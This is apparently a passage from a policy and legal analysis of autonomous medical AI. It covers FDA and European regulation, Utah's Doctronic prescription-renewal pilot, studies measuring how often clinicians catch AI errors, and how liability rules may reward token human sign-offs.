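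FDA held a workshop on AI in radiology in February 2020. According to Fornadel and Moran, the presentations did not suggest that many autonomous products were coming, although some systems in testing were meant to diagnose CT scans that no human would view. That June, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to FDA to oppose moving to autonomous AI. They doubted that FDA could yet ensure its safety in radiology, and they wanted stricter testing and monitoring, as well as more experience with AI supervised by radiologists.

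Radiologists have an obvious financial interest in this argument, but the medical difference is real. A chest X-ray can reveal pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or an early tumor, and doctors expect the radiologist to notice any of them. Even a very accurate program cannot replace that reading if it detects only one of these. IDx-DR has the same limitation, but many of its patients would otherwise have had no eye exam. A hospital that removed the radiologist would give up a broad reading that its patients already receive.

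European regulators have allowed a way around this problem. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own only when it finds no abnormality. It sends all others to a radiologist. The program does not have to name every disease, but it must recognize that something is wrong. Its most dangerous error is therefore reporting an abnormal X-ray as normal, because no radiologist would see it.

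Breast screening may be next. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received a European certification in September 2026 that lets its software report normal breast screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist.

American products have become more ambitious but still keep the radiologist. A chest X-ray program from DeepHealth that gained 510(k) clearance in September 2026 runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, but it is still a detection aid, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). FDA has also granted Breakthrough Device Designation to two programs that draft radiology reports. One is Aidoc's First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*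 (2026). The other belongs to Harrison.ai, whose petition FDA had denied in April. The company announced the designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives developers faster and closer contact with the agency but does not permit them to sell the product.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program of its kind. A clinician has already identified the disease and chosen the drug, so the AI does not diagnose. But the pilot shows how a state, a developer and an insurer can set terms for autonomous medical AI without the FDA.

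A 2024 Utah law lets a state office waive certain rules so that companies can test AI. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic's prescription-renewal system. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must refer the patient to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts.

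The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The terms have since become stricter in one respect. According to iatroX, a software company's blog that cites the state's published answers, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next phase, and the state must still agree. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will review only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker check than the one in the signed agreement.

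Most members of Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped. The board objected that nobody had consulted it first and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, reasoning that the program was already safe because a physician approved every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic*, 2026). That reasoning applies only to phase one, which the pilot is meant to move beyond.

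### Doctronic's first results

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare describes results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. In the 28% of cases where the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

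The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepts it, which favors the AI. For roughly two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician found appropriate on the information available. The physicians also relied on what the AI had collected, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

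About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Mello considers most of the roughly 190 drugs low-risk, though the original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake could cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the licensing board.

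### Who is liable in Utah

Utah waived licensing rules for Doctronic, but injured patients can still sue the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state agencies that signed the agreement. The state agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians who serve only as the "named prescriber" for a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient. A physician's name can therefore appear on a prescription that the physician never assessed. These physicians can still be sued for malpractice.

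Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself, and according to Fortune (2026), the company believes this holds the system to the same legal standard as a human doctor. An insurance policy can't settle that, because it pays claims for which the company is liable, and a court decides whether the company is liable. Still, an insurer that expects to pay for the AI's mistakes has a reason to ask how often they happen. iatroX says the state expects this kind of coverage. Deepika Srivastava of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company says in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that some insurers are adding AI clauses to their policies or selling specialized coverage.

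Doctronic's descriptions of its service could cause trouble in court. Its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal," although the state requires that approval in phase one. Another version of Doctronic's terms calls the service "physician-authorized." The first description suggests that the company is responsible for the decision, while the second suggests that a physician is. According to the state's slides, the company has updated its terms "to clarify liability."

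ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked FDA for permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Avoiding FDA review leaves the company little basis for a preemption defense, as with the chart program.

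Utah is expanding the experiment anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals.

### What made autonomy workable

All these products have a narrow task, which makes their errors easier to measure. IDx could compare each result with an expert grade and calculate how often the program was wrong. An insurer can use that error rate to set a premium, and a clinic can compare it with that of its current screening. Doctronic has weaker evidence, because agreement between an AI and a physician does not show that the patient did well on the drug.

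The products also send difficult cases to a person, which only works if the software identifies them. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 sets of poor-quality photographs, but it gave a negative result for each of the 25 patients whose disease it missed. Annual screening is the main protection for those patients. ChestLink's patients may have no such protection, because many people who have a chest X-ray will not have another soon.

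But a narrow task and a known error rate are not enough to remove the reviewer. Software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke has both, and FDA still authorizes it only to move scans up a radiologist's list. Retinal AI also had the advantage that primary care clinics usually had no eye specialist on site. Autonomy made the test possible in these clinics, where requiring a specialist's review would have brought back the shortage IDx was trying to solve. A hospital that already has radiologists on duty gains less from removing them, and its AI supplier has little reason to take on the liability they now carry.

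## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Suppose two eye specialists each approve a report of no disease from the retinal program. One studied the photographs first and the other only clicked a button, but the clinic's records look the same. To tell a real sign-off from a token one, the clinic would have to check four things:

- The reviewer sees evidence other than the AI's answer, such as the photographs themselves.
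- The reviewer has enough time and skill to interpret that evidence.
- The reviewer disagrees with the AI when the evidence calls for it.
- The disagreement changes what happens to the patient.

Researchers have mostly studied error detection by giving people cases in which the AI is wrong and counting how often they still reach the right answer, which is the catch rate. Reviewers can also reject a correct AI answer, which is called a false override. Both rates matter, but the reader studies FDA asks for need not report either one.

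### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

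| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to a real product. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway.

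*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study that avoided both problems. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in those images.

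The AI's false alarms did no such damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those women with the AI, up from 21% without it. Readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. The researchers therefore advise makers to focus on reducing misses, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. This was a pilot study, and every reader worked without the AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

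False alarms can still mislead inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 unremarkable in both cases. Reviewers also catch some types of false alarm more often than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

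In the retinal patient's case, the program wrongly told the specialist that there was no disease. Experienced mammogram readers caught this kind of error less often with AI than without it.

### Doctors checking language models

Language models produce fluent text that can be harder to check than a mark on a scan. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, and could edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Epocrates adds that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

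Doctors did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, where one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the false details, and the least experienced one left them in. A single error cannot establish a catch rate, and this kind is easy to check against the rest of the record.

Training reviewers to be skeptical is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

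Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered physicians' performance more than these averages suggest, because half of the flawed group's advice was sound and some physicians never looked at the advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

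Another remedy is to show the evidence behind the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA along with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

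Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. To see how well they chose between CORA's answer and their own, the researchers calculated two rates:

- When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time.
- When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

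An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, so these physicians were using some judgment. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The findings still raise doubts about FDA's decision support policy, which relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation, because a plausible basis seems to have made wrong answers more persuasive. Visual explanations may not solve the problem either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy even when it came with such explanations.

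### When the reviewer is less accurate than the AI

A low catch rate can reflect cases that are hard for both people and software, rather than reviewers being misled by the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI, and all eight improved.

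The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those. In another 93, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. When they worked without the AI, they had also been wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12. Most of the uncaught errors therefore came from cases these pathologists could not diagnose correctly on their own, so telling them to be more careful would have changed little.

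The AI was right in 97.7% of the same readings, while pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. That works out to roughly 340 readings in which the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis and the AI had the right one, about 13 times the number of AI errors they avoided. The AI was trained partly on slides from the same hospital, so it might be less accurate elsewhere and leave reviewers more errors to catch.

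In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians also did poorly when they rejected AI advice, reaching the correct diagnosis only 33 times out of 104. Radiologists did better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, where they examined X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. When at least five of them disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. But agreement among five radiologists is much stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion, and a rare bone disease may be a hard test for software.

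The pattern extends to language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but *AI Consilium* notes that the combination was still not clearly better than the AI alone.

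These were written cases, so whoever wrote them had already done part of a doctor's work, such as choosing which symptoms to mention. The results are weak evidence that AI could replace a doctor seeing real patients, but better evidence that adding a person does not automatically make a diagnosis safer.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 patients

Suppose clinics use the retinal program to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have disease. The program detects 900 and misses 100. A specialist then reviews every result and can overrule the program in either direction. The table shows how many people with disease go home without a referral.

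| Reviewer | Program's misses caught | Correct detections overruled | People missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 10% of misses, overrules nothing correct | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches 10%, wrongly overrules 2% | 10 | 18 | 108 |
| Catches 60%, overrules nothing correct | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrules 2% | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrules 7% | 60 | 63 | 103 |

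A reviewer who catches 10% of the program's misses helps very little, even if they never overrule a correct detection. If they wrongly overrule 2% of correct detections, the outcome is worse than with no reviewer. A reviewer who catches 60% of the misses can prevent most of the harm, but the whole benefit is lost if they wrongly overrule 7% of correct detections.

In general, if the program misses *M* people and detects *D*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the misses and wrongly overrules a share *o* of the detections, the final number missed is *M*(1 − *c*) + *D* × *o*. Review reduces missed disease only if *c* × *M* is greater than *o* × *D*. Here *D* is nine times *M*, so the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. A more accurate program needs a more accurate reviewer to improve on it. If the program missed only 10 of the 1,000, the catch rate would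 have to be more than 99 times the false override rate.

Real reviewers can fall short of the easier standard. In *EduPanel* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the specialist in this example would find 44 people the program had missed and send home 90 it had detected. Poor performance is not inevitable, since reviewers of court documents in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes.

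Review also affects healthy people. If the program correctly clears 8,100 of the 9,000 people without disease and the specialist wrongly refers 5% of those 8,100, the review adds 405 unnecessary appointments. A good specialist could also cancel some of the program's 900 unnecessary referrals. To judge whether its reviewer is worth having, a clinic therefore needs all of these rates and the number of patients in each group.

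### How the Swedish breast screening trial used AI

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and the other half had AI-supported screening.

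The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not prove that AI reduced them. Sensitivity improved from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

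Radiologists in MASAI read the mammograms themselves rather than approving a diagnosis from the AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas to help them. If the AI gave a cancer too low a score, the woman lost a second reading, but one radiologist still looked for disease. In the retinal case, the specialist could approve the program's answer without looking for disease.

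The results of MASAI and the British experiment are compatible. Taib and colleagues chose cancers that the AI had missed for the British experiment, while MASAI counted all cancers as they occurred among women attending screening. Readers may do worse on the few cancers the AI misses and still find more in total, because the AI points them to many they would have overlooked. RSNA describes a smaller study in which eye tracking showed that 12 radiologists spent more time on areas with real lesions when they had AI support.

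In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Yet with AI assistance, their overall ability to separate normal from abnormal findings rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

The MASAI trial measured the results of the whole screening process, so it does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. The reduction in radiologists' workload also came largely from removing second readings. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have fewer readings to cut, and the trial did not test removing the only reader.

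### Does working with AI erode skill?

A reviewer who can catch an AI's errors when a clinic installs it may be unable to several years later. The most discussed evidence is an observational study of colonoscopy in Poland, published in 2025. The study compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced software that points out possible polyps. After the software arrived, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these patients.

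The doctors may have come to depend on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study compared earlier examinations with later ones, so other changes over that time could explain the result, such as later patients being less likely to have growths. Once the software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used it, so they did not pick which patients got the AI. A stronger study would randomly give some doctors AI for a period and then test everyone without it. The Polish researchers also did not test whether doctors had become worse at noticing the software's mistakes, the skill a reviewer needs most.

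Evidence about trainees is thinner. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that chatbots encourage learners to accept answers too early come from opinion and survey papers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not reliably distinguish physicians' notes from cases with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's conclusions, but it does not show how they would have handled a wrong one.

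Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but there is little direct evidence of it. It would be most serious in clinics where the AI is usually right, because reviewers there would get the least practice at disagreeing with it.

### When disagreement has no effect

After spotting an error, a reviewer still has to get it fixed. A reviewer can simply replace a single wrong diagnosis, but fixing an error is harder when an AI works through a case in steps, ordering tests and planning treatment. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared two ways of responding to errors by this kind of system. Of 236 errors, the AI had resolved 26.6% by the next checkpoint after a bare rejection and 86.2% after a structured correction.

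In a separate analysis, 24% of errors disappeared without any intervention, so rejecting an answer without correcting it may accomplish almost nothing. But new and potentially unsafe problems followed 45.1% of corrections within two checkpoints, compared with 28.3% of bare rejections. A reviewer of such a system needs a way to explain what is wrong and time to check what the AI does next, which an approval screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't provide.

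The health insurer Cigna had a process for reviewing payment claims, rather than diagnoses, that allegedly left almost no room for disagreement. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, who investigated Cigna in 2023, write that regulators expect this doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise. Cigna had a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," that picked out claims for its doctors to deny.

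According to internal documents described by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors used a system that let them reject claims without opening patients' files. They used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's statement that "We literally click and submit."

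Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) explains that the case depended on whether an algorithm, rather than a human, can provide the individual review that state law requires. Cigna rejected the allegations and called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors," according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

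If the reported times are accurate, the process was not a real sign-off, however good the reviewers' judgment was. Reviewers in automation bias experiments get the scan or the case description, but a doctor who never opens the file has only the system's answer and can catch an error only by luck.

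## Do the combined rules reward token sign-offs?

Before selling the retinal program, its developer has to decide whether a specialist will look at the photographs. The decision affects how much evidence FDA wants, whether federal law can block a patient's lawsuit, and who pays for a missed diagnosis. But the rules don't require the developer to find out how many of the program's errors the specialist would catch.

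### Four designs compared

The table compares the incentives for four designs. The last column is a judgment based on tort doctrine and a handful of cases, because too few patients have sued over diagnostic AI for anyone to measure the shares.

| Design | Regulatory burden | Chance of preemption | Developer's likely share of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated decision support | No FDA submission, if the software meets the four criteria | None under § 360k(a), which covers only devices | Low, because a clinician makes the decision |
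| Cleared assistive AI | 510(k) clearance, often with a study of whether readers improve | Low, unless a special control addresses the exact point | Low to moderate, because a clinician can share the blame |
| De Novo autonomous AI | Clinical evidence that the software works alone, plus special controls | Uncertain, because trial courts disagree | High, because no clinician interprets the case |
| PMA autonomous AI | The strictest review, usually with a controlled clinical study and a factory inspection | High, except for parallel claims | High for the few claims that survive |

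Adding a clinician usually means less regulation and a smaller share of the liability for the maker. Preemption creates the opposite incentive, because makers that went through the strictest review are the best protected from lawsuits. The retinal developer normally could not choose that review, since FDA has already put this type of software in Class II.

The first company to market an autonomous device faces the heaviest regulatory burden, because later competitors can use the 510(k) pathway. For those competitors, leaving out the human reviewer may add more in liability than in regulatory costs.

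### What a reviewer saves the developer

A simple model adds these costs together:

*Developer's cost = regulatory cost + review cost it bears + (harms × share of harms that become paid claims × average payment × developer's share × chance the claim is not preempted)*

Suppose a program screens 1,000,000 patients, and its errors would injure 500 of them if nobody checked its results. Five percent of injuries lead to a payment, the average payment is $200,000, and preemption blocks none of the claims. A token sign-off prevents 25 injuries and costs the developer nothing, because the clinic's specialist spends a few seconds clicking "approve." Real review prevents 250 injuries, but the developer must pay $2 million toward the specialists' time. These numbers are invented and leave out regulatory cost.

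| Version | Harms | Developer's share | Liability cost | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 500 | 90% | $4.5 million | $0 | $4.5 million |
| Token sign-off | 475 | 30% | $1.425 million | $0 | $1.425 million |
| Real review | 250 | 30% | $0.75 million | $2 million | $2.75 million |

The token sign-off is the cheapest version for the developer, although 95% of the injuries still happen. Real review prevents another 225 injuries at a cost of about $8,900 each, which is well worth paying if an injury costs a patient $200,000. But each prevented injury saves the developer only $3,000 on average, because one injury in 20 leads to a payment and the developer pays 30% of it.

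Real review becomes cheaper than token review once about 15% of injuries lead to a payment. At that rate, each prevented injury saves the developer $9,000 on average. The share of missed diagnoses that lead to a payment may never come close to 15%, because patients so rarely discover them.

The result also depends on the developer's share of each claim. If the developer had to pay 90% of every claim regardless of who signed off, the token version would cost $4.275 million and real review $4.25 million, so real review would be slightly cheaper.

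The clinic and the specialist pay the other 70%, and real review would cut their liability from $3.325 million to $1.75 million. That $1.575 million saving would not cover the $2 million bill for review either. But together they and the developer would save $2.25 million, so both sides could gain by splitting the bill. A contract could arrange this. However, a careful specialist and one who clicks to approve without reviewing can leave identical records, so the developer would need some other way to check that the review it was paying for was real.

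A reviewer can make patients worse off and still save the developer money. If the developer bears 30% of the liability, injuries would have to rise from 500 to 1,500 before a token reviewer cost the developer as much as having no reviewer.

Preemption would make the version with no reviewer cheaper than the token sign-off if it blocked more than about 68% of claims against that version, leaving aside the cost of stricter FDA review. The developer would then have a reason to seek premarket approval where it could, but little financial reason to prevent the remaining 500 injuries.

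The model also leaves out some risks of a token sign-off. Under joint and several liability, the developer may have to pay whatever the specialist cannot. Jurors who saw internal tests in which reviewers caught almost no errors might assign the developer far more than 30% of the fault, or add punitive damages. A developer might skip the tests to avoid creating that evidence.

### What developers are known to have done

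Software companies do change their products to stay out of device regulation. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, writes that many makers of electronic medical records limited their software's features to avoid "costly and uncertain regulation." Gottlieb ran FDA from 2017 to 2019, so he was well placed to know. But he gives no figures, names no companies, and was arguing for looser rules. The conduct he describes also differs from a token sign-off, because these companies left out analytical tools rather than adding a doctor to approve the results.

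Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, is a more specific example. According to a published account quoted in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), the team worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure the system counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. This shows developers paying attention to the boundary while they design, but it is not evidence of a sham. Duke consulted the regulators openly, and the account does not suggest that its clinicians ignored the alerts or approved them blindly. FDA now treats sepsis alarms of this kind as devices.

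Product labels give mixed support to the prediction. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 machine-learning devices that FDA authorized between May 2021 and April 2023, nearly all of which analyzed images. It rated 52% as assistive, meaning that users had to confirm or approve the device's output. Another 27% provided information autonomously and 21% made decisions autonomously, so autonomy is fairly common by this measure.

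Autonomous AI is much rarer if the term covers only products that let people act on a diagnosis before a clinician has interpreted the case. Software that moves a scan up a radiologist's list needs no one's approval to do so, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Few American products meet the stricter definition, and the retinal programs are the main examples. AdvaMed (2025), the trade association for device makers, describes one that gives a screening result with no clinician reading the photographs. The model predicts that such products will be scarce, but so does every other explanation for keeping a reviewer, so their scarcity is weak evidence about motive.

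A label can also differ from how software is used in a clinic. European law separates software that informs a decision from software that drives one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this distinction depends on the purpose the maker states, even though the software's real influence depends on how people behave when they use it.

Contracts, such as the license in *Sampson*, are better evidence that developers try to shift liability. Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that such contractual limits distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make injured people less likely to recover money. But a company can write such a term while sincerely expecting the doctor to check the result, and software makers were disclaiming liability long before they sold diagnostic AI.

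Lawyers have noticed the incentive. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns device makers to "tread carefully" with AI that bypasses physicians, such as a program that picks out normal images no doctor needs to read, because the makers could lose the learned intermediary defense or become liable for malpractice. Black's suggestion that companies present a tool as an adjunct to medical judgment follows the same logic. Both are advice and don't show how clients responded.

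### The Chamber of Commerce's warning

In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, AI companies and hospitals, commented on FDA's discussion paper about generative AI. It supported assessing both how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. But it worried that under FDA's grid, a small difference in how a company describes a device could bring much heavier requirements. It wrote that manufacturers "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk."

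The Chamber's warning is useful because the group represents the manufacturers. But it is a forecast about a grid that FDA has only put up for discussion, and the Chamber names no company that has behaved this way. The Chamber also had a reason to stress the danger, since it wants requirements to rise gradually and does not want the grid to determine a device's review route.

The warning covers category boundaries in general, but adding a human reviewer would be an obvious way to cross one, because FDA's grid puts supervised actions below fully autonomous ones. The Chamber's own proposal would leave that option open by having FDA consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the patient. A highly qualified specialist who approves every result within seconds would meet that description. Elsewhere the Chamber refers to "meaningful human oversight,"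 which is a better standard if someone measures it.

No public document appears to show a developer of diagnostic AI choosing a reviewer it knew to be ineffective so that the reviewer would take the blame. The closest known case involves Cigna, but Cigna is an insurer that used its own doctors, in a field where many states require a doctor to make the decision.

### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

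The Cigna case suggests that some sign-offs happen simply because the law requires them. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so, as Crootof and colleagues point out, software that recommends a drug needs a person to prescribe it, even if that person adds nothing to the decision.

Utah offers a rough test of whether companies keep human reviewers mainly because of licensing law or liability. Doctronic's doctors were still reviewing every AI prescription renewal in July 2026, but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to the Associated Press. If liability were the main reason, Doctronic should want to keep its doctors even after the state stops requiring them. Evidence from one company that mostly renews low-risk drugs can't settle the question for cancer diagnosis. More tests may follow, because Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers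 in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

Payment is another reason to keep the radiologist. American insurers generally pay a radiologist to interpret a scan, so a hospital that removed the radiologist could lose the fee. Autonomous retinal screening has its own billing code, which removes this obstacle. Clinics have still been slow to adopt it, so payment seems to be only part of the explanation.

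Doctors have also fought to keep their role. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI and wrote the template for many of the licensing bills, blames the resistance on economic interests and concern about jobs. Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a person whose role in an automated process is to preserve a job. They consider it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

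The doctors could be right despite their self-interest. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that a patient's history or situation has often changed after six months, so a drug that was once appropriate may not be anymore. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program started. The only publication on Doctronic's technology at that time was a paper by the company's scientists. It tested diagnosis rather than renewals, and the system agreed with human doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations.

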